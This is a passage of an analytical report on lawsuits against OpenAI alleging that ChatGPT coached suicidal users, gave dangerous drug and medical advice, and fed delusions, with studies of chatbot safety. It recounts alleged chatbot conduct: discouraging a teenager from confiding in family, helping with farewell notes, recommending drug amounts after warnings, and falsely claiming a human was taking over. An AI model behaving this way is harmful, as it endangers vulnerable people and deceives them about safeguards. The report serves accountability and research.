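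Both defendants were human, and courts have not settled how far free speech protects a chatbot's replies. In an early ruling in May 2025, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The eight states can avoid part of this problem because their main claims concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT.

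### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork. Within a few months he was telling it that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life, and in January 2025 he began asking about ways to die. He died on April 11. His parents, Matthew and Maria, looked through his phone for an explanation and found the conversations, which filled more than 3,000 printed pages.

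The Raine family sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In September, Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had gone from a homework helper to a confidant and then a "suicide coach".

The parents' complaint quotes or describes exchanges at nearly every grade:

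| Grade | What the Raines allege ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| Failing to refer to help | Carried on the conversation, and alerted nobody, after Adam told it that he had attempted suicide |
| Validating despair | Told him that many anxious people find comfort in thinking of suicide as a way out |
| Discouraging contact | Called it wise not to open up to his mother; said his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see"; advised him against leaving out a sign of his plans that he hoped his family would find |
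| Giving practical help | Answered questions about methods, offered to draft a farewell note, and commented on a photograph of his preparations in his last hours |
| Urging the act | Told him that he did not owe his parents his survival |

The last of these comes close to urging suicide, but the published exchanges contain no outright instruction to die. Much of the coaching was competent help, in a sympathetic tone, with whatever Adam brought up. That fits the account of sycophancy in long conversations better than it fits the idea that a chatbot talked a healthy boy into suicide.

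The exchange about the sign is probably the worst. Adam had written that he wanted someone to find it and stop him. He was asking for rescue, and almost any reply would have been better than telling him to keep it hidden.

#### The figures each side uses

The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, a ratio of six to one. The ratio is weak evidence of coaching because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than most teenagers do, and a good reply to a suicidal person also contains the word. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no sign that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal.

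The complaint's figures on monitoring are harder for OpenAI to explain. According to the complaint, the company's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If so, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the danger while ChatGPT continued the conversation. OpenAI said on the day of the suit that it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, to protect their privacy. That policy is defensible because a police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis, but it doesn't explain why the warnings didn't change ChatGPT's replies.

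OpenAI's main figure is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. *The Washington Post*, in *A teen's final weeks with ChatGPT illustrate the AI suicide crisis* (2025), reported 74 warnings pointing him to a crisis line. The two counts may measure different things, but both show that ChatGPT often referred him to help. The case therefore depends on what else it told him, because those referrals don't excuse practical help with suicide on his last night.

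#### The amended complaint

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct as well as carelessness, citing changes in the company's written rules for its models. Earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the family says, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to keep the conversation going and let users feel heard. In February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of prohibited subjects and instead told the model to "take care in risky situations."

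The amended complaint says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen messages a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. The April figures come to about 50 messages with self-harm language a day, far more than the 20 or so flagged messages a week in the first complaint, so the two counts must use different definitions.

The rule change is less sinister than the Raines suggest, because a flat refusal can feel like a rejection to someone who has just admitted to wanting to die, and crisis counselors are trained to keep people talking. But OpenAI replaced a crude rule that a model could easily follow with a looser one that required judgment. It needed good evidence that GPT-4o had that judgment, and the family alleges that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing to release it before a Google product.

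#### OpenAI's answer in court

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, including the rule on parental permission and the bans on using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said his chat logs showed that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored him when he reached out. In a blog post, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, which protects the family's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either side's excerpts.

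OpenAI's best argument is about Adam's history, which makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But that argument doesn't help OpenAI much on the narrower question of whether ChatGPT coached him. People who are already suicidal are the most likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide, and a product open to teenagers has to be safe for them.

The argument about terms of use is much weaker. It amounts to a claim that Adam broke a contract by being suicidal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. The argument could also hurt OpenAI in the states' lawsuits, which accuse it of assuring parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers. Terms that put the risk back on the teenager make that assurance look less credible.

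OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. That defense looks weak because ChatGPT composes its own replies.

#### Where the case stands

The Raine case has no reported verdict or settlement as of early December 2026. California's courts have set up a joint proceeding for many of the private suits, in which a single judge handles the steps before trial. This avoids repeated arguments over the same internal documents but can slow down the earliest cases.

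In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including the one over the 14-year-old in Florida. If OpenAI also settled with the Raines, the family would be spared a trial, and the eight states would not learn how a jury views the strongest individual case that any of them is known to cite.

### Other deaths in private lawsuits

News reports on the eight complaints identify no other suicide that the states rely on. The deaths below come from private suits. They show what kind of evidence the states could use, but they are not yet known to be part of the states' case.

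Most of them come from seven suits that two legal organizations filed in California on November 6, 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) says the plaintiffs are families of people who died "at the inducement" of GPT-4o and survivors of delusions. Four of the seven suits involve suicides, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (2025).

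#### Teenagers

Only one of those four people, Amaurie Lacey of Georgia, was a minor. He was 17 when he died in June 2025. His father alleges that ChatGPT gave Lacey practical information about how to die after Lacey had turned to it for help. The complaint, quoted in The Answer Detroit's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, also alleges that his death was the foreseeable result of a decision to "curtail safety testing". Much less is publicly known about his conversations than about Adam Raine's.

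The states' announcements focus mostly on teenagers, but most of the known private cases about suicide involve adults. This weakens the idea that the danger comes mainly from immaturity. Protections for teenagers, however good, would not have applied to most of the people who died.

#### Adults

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after talking with ChatGPT for hours about his plans. His parents allege that ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his decision, which would put the case near the top of the scale. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025) reviewed the chat logs for CNN and reported that ChatGPT first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours. It also falsely told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he had asked about a similar message earlier, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't hand him over to anyone.

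The family of Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT told him OpenAI's human reviewers would alert the authorities if a user described an imminent and specific plan. The family says he then described such a plan and nobody came.

These two exchanges are less shocking than the ones about methods, but they may suit a consumer protection case better. If the logs are accurate, ChatGPT made a false statement about its safety features in both exchanges, each time to a person who was relying on it.

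The fourth person in the group to die by suicide was Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old from Oregon. His wife attributes his death to delusions that grew while he was using ChatGPT, so his case fits the states' allegations about delusions more closely than those about coaching.

Other suits followed in 2026, including one Kristie Carrier filed in June over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman of defective design and failure to warn, and brings a claim under California's unfair competition law. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports the mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The states' suits also combine claims about a dangerous product with claims about unfair business practices.

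### Where the boundary is hard to draw

#### Fiction

A chatbot that refused to help with any scene about suicide would be of little use to novelists who write about it, but users can also present real questions about suicide as fiction. Hill (2025), in *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In*, reported that Adam Raine sometimes said his questions were research for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. If OpenAI argues that he evaded its safeguards, his parents can respond that ChatGPT showed him how.

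The rest of the conversation should determine how ChatGPT responds to a request for a realistic scene. Such a request is ordinary from a stranger but alarming from someone who has already described an attempt. ChatGPT had that context and should have used it. Altman instead drew a line by age in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), writing that ChatGPT should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. The rule is simple and probably right for teenagers, but it does not protect an adult in Adam's state of mind.

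Age limits would not protect adults like Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in late 2025. His mother alleges in a suit filed in January 2026 that ChatGPT rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, his favorite childhood book, into what she calls a "suicide lullaby". If ChatGPT wrote a poem that made dying sound peaceful for a man who had said he was thinking of suicide, it validated his despair in an unusually persuasive form, even though a poem contains no instructions and many people find comfort in poems about death.

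#### Replies that help and harm at once

A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line and give harmful assistance in the same conversation. The journalist Laura Reiley described a similar mix in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Her daughter Sophie, who was 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts while hiding them from her therapist. ChatGPT repeatedly urged her to seek professional help and suggested sensible ways to cope. It also helped her improve her farewell note so that it would hurt her family less. Reiley complained that ChatGPT told no one about Sophie's suicidal thoughts, which a human therapist might have had a duty to act on. She did not accuse it of telling her daughter to die.

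Such a conversation can fairly be graded by its most harmful reply, since a user can ignore the referral and still act on the other replies. OpenAI's 100 referrals to Adam Raine would then help in judging how careful the company was, but not whether ChatGPT coached him. Many of the conversations in these lawsuits would pass a test that checks only whether a crisis line appears.

#### Questions with more than one meaning

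Some factual questions are dangerous to answer for only a few of the people who ask them. A nurse, a worried parent and a suicidal teenager may all ask about the same risk in almost the same words. Refusing everyone withholds safety information from people who need it, but ChatGPT will sometimes help a person to die if it answers everyone. To reply well, it has to notice distress, which is difficult when the user hides it.

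### How chatbots answer suicidal users

The lawsuits describe conversations that lawyers chose for being terrible. Researchers have tried to find out how chatbots respond more generally by sending them prepared messages and grading the replies. The results are mixed and depend heavily on how directly the message mentions suicide and how long the conversation has lasted.

#### Single questions

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor, Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how risky it would be to answer each one. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the three directly answered the questions rated very high risk. For questions one level below, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78%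 of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also avoided many harmless questions, such as requests for statistics.

The chatbots therefore handled questions at the extremes well but did badly on those in between. The hard cases in the lawsuits fall roughly in that middle range, though the researchers sent each question without any preceding conversation.

The same research group had found that chatbots can judge replies to suicidal people fairly well. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), by McBain and colleagues, tested three models on a standard exam for counselors, which involves rating possible replies to suicidal clients in 24 scenarios. GPT-4o scored about as well as counselors with a master's degree, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher. All three models rated replies more favorably than experts did. Given GPT-4o's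 score, ignorance is not a good explanation for its replies to Adam Raine, but writing a reply to a boy who wants agreement is harder than rating one on a test.

#### Hints and disguised distress

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with messages that only implied danger. In one, a user mentions losing a job and then asks an innocent-looking factual question that a therapist would recognize as a warning sign. Some chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and answered the question. Across several kinds of symptoms, even the better models replied appropriately only about 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists.

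In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages that became steadily more alarming. None met the researchers' strict standard for an adequate response. The researchers rated about half as marginal and the rest as inadequate, often because a chatbot failed to give the right emergency number for the user's country. The result concerns failures to refer users to help, which are the mildest grade on the scale and a long way from coaching.

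#### Tests with fictional teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, came closer to the states' allegations. The group's researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 such prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Some replies were farewell notes addressed to an imaginary child's parents.

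The group wrote its prompts to provoke bad answers, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers receive them. It also collected those replies through OpenAI's service for software developers, which lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. Even so, a 13-year-old in distress may well ask for exactly what the researchers did.

### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI says its models have improved a good deal. Its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations said clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, OpenAI's automated grading scored the updated GPT-5 at 91% compliance with the desired behavior. The version OpenAI had released that August scored 77%, failing nearly a quarter of the tests. The clinicians agreed with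 one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what a desirable reply was, so some, but not all, of the remaining failures are matters of opinion.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate reached the opposite conclusion about the August version. For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), it sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o and judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 43% of GPT-4o's. The difference of 11 replies could easily be chance, but it is still hard to reconcile with a large improvement. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Such an invitation is a bad way to end a reply to a child who has asked about self-harm. OpenAI objected that the test did not use ChatGPT itself and did not account for the October update.

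A competitor's results suggest that improvement is possible but that long conversations remain harder to handle. Anthropic reported in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that posed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1, released that August. When Opus 4.5 took over real conversations that had already gone wrong under older models, it responded appropriately only 70% of the time. Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself, but the drop from 98.6% to 70% fits what the families describe, because Adam Raine's last conversation followed months of bad replies.

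*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports an independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's feature for medical questions. The feature is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared less reliably when the user had a specific plan than when the user had none, the opposite of what a clinician would want. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 attempts, but in none of 16 after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message. Because irrelevant details could switch this safeguard off, it probably had too little testing, and OpenAI released it after promising to do better.

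OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens reduces exposure to self-harm content, but Common Sense Media said in October 2026 that some of its protections do not work as intended, according to AsiaOne. Most published tests cover models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are better evidence about the models OpenAI sold in 2025 than about how ChatGPT would respond to a teenager today.

Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit, Vishwanath and Pea, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people harmed by an app are less likely to be available to answer a survey about it. Still, those thirty reports are a good reason for ChatGPT not to end the conversation whenever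 a user mentions suicide. The better remedy is a chatbot that keeps listening, refuses practical help with suicide however the user asks for it, and keeps trying to involve another person.

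## Dangerous medical and drug advice

All eight states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, but news reports connect the allegation to only one person, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. Iowa cites a suit by parents whom Opsahl's article doesn't name, but the article links to SFGate's report on Nelson's death.

According to Opsahl, Iowa's petition alleges that ChatGPT gave false medical advice, while Levy and Iowa's attorney general call the advice dangerous. Most of what ChatGPT allegedly told Nelson on his last night was dangerous without being false.

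Nelson's parents cite OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, about a third of American adults said they had used a chatbot for physical health information in the past year.

### Three ways advice can be dangerous

The allegation covers three different failures:

- **A factual error** is wrong whoever asks. ChatGPT might misstate what a medicine does, or recommend something poisonous.
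- **A correct answer to the wrong person** is accurate but harmful because of who receives it. The usual amount of a medicine is printed on its packaging, yet a chatbot shouldn't help someone with a drug problem plan around it.
- **False reassurance** leads a person to take a risk or put off seeing a doctor. Each sentence may be defensible, and the reply may even include a warning.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a likely factual error by ChatGPT. A 60-year-old man consulted it about cutting down on table salt, replaced the salt with a toxic substitute for three months, and spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the chat log, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, it named the same substitute without a specific health warning.

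More medical knowledge would prevent many errors like that one, but it would help much less with the other two failures, which depend on whether the chatbot uses what the person has told it.

### The death of Sam Nelson

Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023, as a high school student, for homework and computer problems. He once told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it could reach everything on the internet, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that covered the family's complaint in detail.

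According to the complaint, he began asking ChatGPT in January 2024 how to take drugs safely. ChatGPT refused at first, and a screenshot from April 9, 2024 shows one such refusal. OpenAI released GPT-4o the next month, and the family says ChatGPT then began to suggest amounts suited to his weight and ways to get the effects he wanted. It also offered tips on his audio setup, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story.

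The family blames both the new model and OpenAI's written rules for its models. The complaint says the updated rules told ChatGPT to "inform, not influence" on subjects including drug use, and to avoid sounding preachy. That guidance is reasonable for an adult who wants to know the risks of drinking, but by June 2024 ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Nelson had a serious substance use problem. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT used such details to personalize its advice when it should have referred him to professional help.

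The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT backed down when Nelson showed even mild displeasure with its advice, a form of sycophancy that could be fatal in this setting. By the end, he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

#### The last night

In the early hours of May 31, 2025, Nelson had been drinking and had taken a large amount of a herbal supplement. He told ChatGPT how much he had taken and asked whether a prescription drug would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT told him to be careful and said the mixture might be unsafe. The Star reports that it then suggested an amount "if you're gonna do it anyway". His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, found him dead later that day.

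His parents say ChatGPT told him the combination was safe, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, and Iowa's petition repeats the claim. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. But the family's complaint says that earlier in the same conversation ChatGPT had described mixing drugs of this type as "how people stop breathing".

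Those warnings may hurt OpenAI more than they help it, though the company will probably emphasize them. They suggest that ChatGPT had the relevant information and recommended the drug anyway. A warning followed by a precise amount can also be more persuasive than no warning, because it gives the impression that someone has weighed the danger and found a safe dose.

ChatGPT's response to Nelson's next symptoms was arguably worse. He developed blurred vision and hiccups, which the complaint describes as possible signs of shallow breathing. ChatGPT offered to suggest further remedies if the nausea hadn't passed in an hour, but did not tell him to get medical help. Whatever one's approach to talking with drug users, a person who reports new symptoms after taking several substances needs emergency help.

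#### The suit and OpenAI's reply

Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. Their 57-page complaint makes nine claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that it also accuses ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. The parents invoke two California laws. One bars an AI system from implying that its advice comes from a licensed health professional. The other bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Both laws took effect in January 2026, after Nelson died, so OpenAI may dispute whether they apply.

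OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told CBS News that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and current safeguards identify distress and guide users to real-world help. OpenAI did not dispute the exchanges in its statement, and retiring GPT-4o does not resolve the allegation about what the company told customers while it was selling the model.

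Causation is a better defense. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Times* that finding a single cause is impossible in most of the suits against OpenAI. He was talking mainly about psychological harm. In an overdose, toxicology can establish which substances killed someone, but not that Nelson would have left out the last substance if ChatGPT had refused. He was already taking drugs, and he raised the idea himself. A jury could still find that a clear "no" and an instruction to call for help would have given him a much better chance of surviving.

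Nelson was legally an adult when he died, so protections for users under 18 would not have covered his last conversations.

#### Whether ChatGPT should refuse drug questions

Nelson's parents want the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about illicit drugs and end conversations automatically in a medical emergency. Refusing all such questions would roughly restore how ChatGPT behaved in April 2024. Many public health workers favor harm reduction, which accepts that some people will use drugs and tries to make that less dangerous. They would object that people who get no answer will ask a friend or an online forum instead. Nelson's history partly supports this objection, since the early refusals did not stop him from asking.

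But much of what the complaint describes, such as helping a teenager get a stronger effect, isn't harm reduction. Harm reduction includes warning someone about a dangerous mixture and explaining the signs of an overdose. ChatGPT could refuse to recommend amounts and combinations for recreational use while still answering questions about danger, which seems better than refusing to discuss drugs at all or giving the answers Nelson got. Ending the conversation in an emergency could be a mistake, because the user may be alone and ChatGPT could keep telling them to call for help.

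### Reassurance that delays care

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed a second private suit in July 2026. He alleges that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months and coached him to stay away from the hospital as blood clots formed in his lungs, according to Tech Justice Law. He nearly died. According to a summary of the complaint in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, his doctors attributed the clots to long immobility from following ChatGPT's advice. The eight states are not known to cite his case.

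Winters also says that ChatGPT's disclaimers became rarer over time. Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found a similar decline between generations of models in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*. About 26% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but fewer than 1% did by 2025. Disclaimers are a weak safeguard, as Nelson's last night suggests, but the rarer they are, the harder it is for OpenAI to say that ChatGPT reminds users it isn't a doctor.

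The test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found the faulty crisis banner, mainly measured whether the product directs people to the right level of care. Doctors wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the replies about emergencies, including cases of impending respiratory failure, for which it advised an appointment within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice when the message mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor, usually toward less urgent care.

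Nelson's parents cite this study and want the court to pause ChatGPT Health. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product. The objection is fair because real users can answer follow-up questions, but they also leave things out.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes the most informative experiment, which tested that problem directly. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use, which for most was a search engine.

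| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | About the same as people using the models |

The models had the relevant medical knowledge, but most of it did not appear in the participants' answers. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others picked the wrong condition from a list of possibilities they were given. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

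This result counts against any claim that a high score on a medical exam makes a chatbot safe for the public. Participants who used their usual sources chose about equally badly, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o made people's decisions about care worse. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and all three models are now old.

Chatbots' answers to everyday health questions look better when doctors grade only the text. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), 34 people at a university asked four chatbots about 212 real or imagined health concerns, and doctors judged 76% of the answers accurate. About one in four was inaccurate, which is a high rate for a source that people consult without a doctor present, though an inaccurate answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

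Users can't be relied on to catch bad medical answers. For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn, Sarabu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers. Participants trusted GPT-3 answers that doctors had rated inaccurate about as much as answers written by doctors, and many said they would act on the inaccurate answers.

A model can also comply with a request for false medical advice even when it has the information to recognize the error. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao, Sasse and colleagues asked models to write warnings telling people to switch from one medicine to another, although both were the same drug under different names. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models complied every time. When the researchers added that the models could refuse and should first recall facts about the drugs, GPT-4o refused most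 of the requests. OpenAI could therefore have reduced this kind of failure without training the model on more medical information.

### Evidence of benefit

GPT-4o has helped trained clinicians make fewer errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions and flagged possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared, and OpenAI took part in it. Unlike Nelson, the clinicians could also recognize a bad suggestion.

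Newer models also do better on OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei, Soskin Hicks and colleagues, 2025), which grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-4o earned 32% of the available points, o3 earned 60%, and GPT-5 later reached 67%. Nelson's parents' complaint is probably referring to this test when it states, according to PPC Land, that a newer model did not pass 70% on "realistic" conversations. The score measures how much of an ideal answer a reply contained, so 67% doesn't mean that a third of the replies were unsafe.

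ChatGPT may also be the only medical advice available to someone who has a worrying symptom at 3 a.m. or lacks insurance. A good answer can get that person to a hospital in time, but such cases will not appear in lawsuits.

### One death and an average error rate

Nelson's death and the studies support different claims. If the chat logs are genuine, his case shows that ChatGPT could give a vulnerable user advice that no competent pharmacist would give, after months of signs that he was in danger. One case is enough to show that, but it is almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT gives such advice.

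The studies measure how often milder failures occur. Most of them grade single answers or short conversations, while Nelson's lasted for many months. They also can't rule out rare but dangerous replies. If a chatbot answered 960 test questions without one dangerous reply, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 320, by the usual statistical rule. A test that size would be very unlikely to detect a rate of one in a million, which among 40 million people a day would mean about 40 dangerous replies daily. Averages also hide bad replies. When *HealthBench* counted only the worst of 16 replies to each conversation, o3's score fell by about a third.

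The states can't use Nelson's death to argue that ChatGPT's medical advice is usually dangerous, nor can OpenAI use a good average to argue that the advice was safe for him. For a deception claim, neither his overdose nor a published error rate can prove what OpenAI knew, so the states' best argument combines both with the company's own records. Those records could show how often ChatGPT recommended drug amounts to users whose drug problems it had already stored in memory, and whether OpenAI knew this when it told the public that the product was safe.

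## Reinforcing delusions

The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, but news reports on their complaints name no user to whom this happened. The two individual cases that Opsahl found in Iowa's petition concern a suicide and an overdose. The public evidence on ChatGPT and delusions comes from private lawsuits, journalists who have read chat logs, and a small body of research. These sources provide fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT has deepened delusions in people who were already ill or becoming ill, but much weaker evidence that it has made healthy people psychotic.

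The states' reported wording mostly fits the better-supported version. In Stan's summary, Arkansas alleges that ChatGPT "fed delusions", and Nebraska's announcement, published by KVSH, refers to "encouraging paranoias and delusions". Both verbs suggest that the belief had already begun to form.

### Delusion, psychosis and mania

A delusion, unlike an ordinary mistake, doesn't shift in response to evidence. A man who wrongly suspects his neighbor of stealing a letter will usually drop the idea when the letter turns up. If he is delusional, he may decide that the neighbor put it back to fool him. Paranoia is unfounded suspicion that other people mean harm, and it can fall well short of a delusion.

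Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that aren't there) and badly disorganized thinking. Mania is a period, usually lasting a week or more, of unusually high or irritable mood and great energy. Manic people sleep little, talk fast and often take risks. In severe cases they may have delusions, typically about having a special talent or mission. They may also write to a chatbot all night, so heavy use of ChatGPT can be an early symptom of illness as well as a possible cause.

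"AI psychosis" is a press term that appears in neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the DSM and the ICD. It implies that AI was the cause, which is usually disputed, and many of the reported cases involve delusions without the other signs of psychosis. "AI delusional disorder", Tech Justice Law Project's label for its seven California suits, describes the symptoms better. It isn't a diagnosis either, although it sounds like one because "delusional disorder" is a recognized diagnosis.

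### Four claims about cause

People who say that ChatGPT "drove someone insane" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT causes a delusion in a healthy person | A study that follows users and similar non-users from before anyone is ill and finds more new delusions among the users. In a single case, a medical history with no known risk and a chat log in which the belief first appears |
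| ChatGPT triggers a delusion in a person at risk | The same comparison among people with a risk factor, such as an earlier episode or a family history, and proof that the heavy use came before the symptoms |
| ChatGPT deepens an existing delusion | Dated evidence of the belief before the conversations, and of greater certainty or new false beliefs after ChatGPT agreed with it |
| ChatGPT only appears in the delusion's content | Signs that the illness would have taken the same course anyway, such as similar episodes before the person used a chatbot |

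The last possibility is worth taking seriously because delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed that their enemies controlled them with an "influencing machine". Later patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages.

Many ChatGPT users will also develop psychosis by coincidence. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner, Kirkbride and Jones, 2019) estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 100 million ChatGPT users, that would be about 27,000 a year, or more than 500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have been talking to it constantly when they fell ill.

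But ChatGPT can agree with a user's delusion, unlike a television that a viewer believes is sending him messages. This makes deepening the most plausible of the four claims. It is also the easiest to prove in an individual case, because the chat log records both the belief and the reply.

The states could base their deception claim on ChatGPT deepening delusions, without showing that it caused them, if OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it confirmed the delusions of people with mental illness.

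### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself in early August 2025. They lived together in her house in Greenwich, Connecticut. *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (Jargon and Kessler, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, draws on hours of video of his ChatGPT conversations that he had posted online.

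Soelberg's troubles began long before those conversations. He moved in with his mother after a divorce in 2018, and police reports from that year on describe heavy drinking, threats of suicide and a suicide attempt. No diagnosis of a psychotic illness has become public. By 2025 he believed conspirators were watching him and that his mother was one of them.

#### The exchanges

The published conversations show ChatGPT accepting this belief and adding to it:

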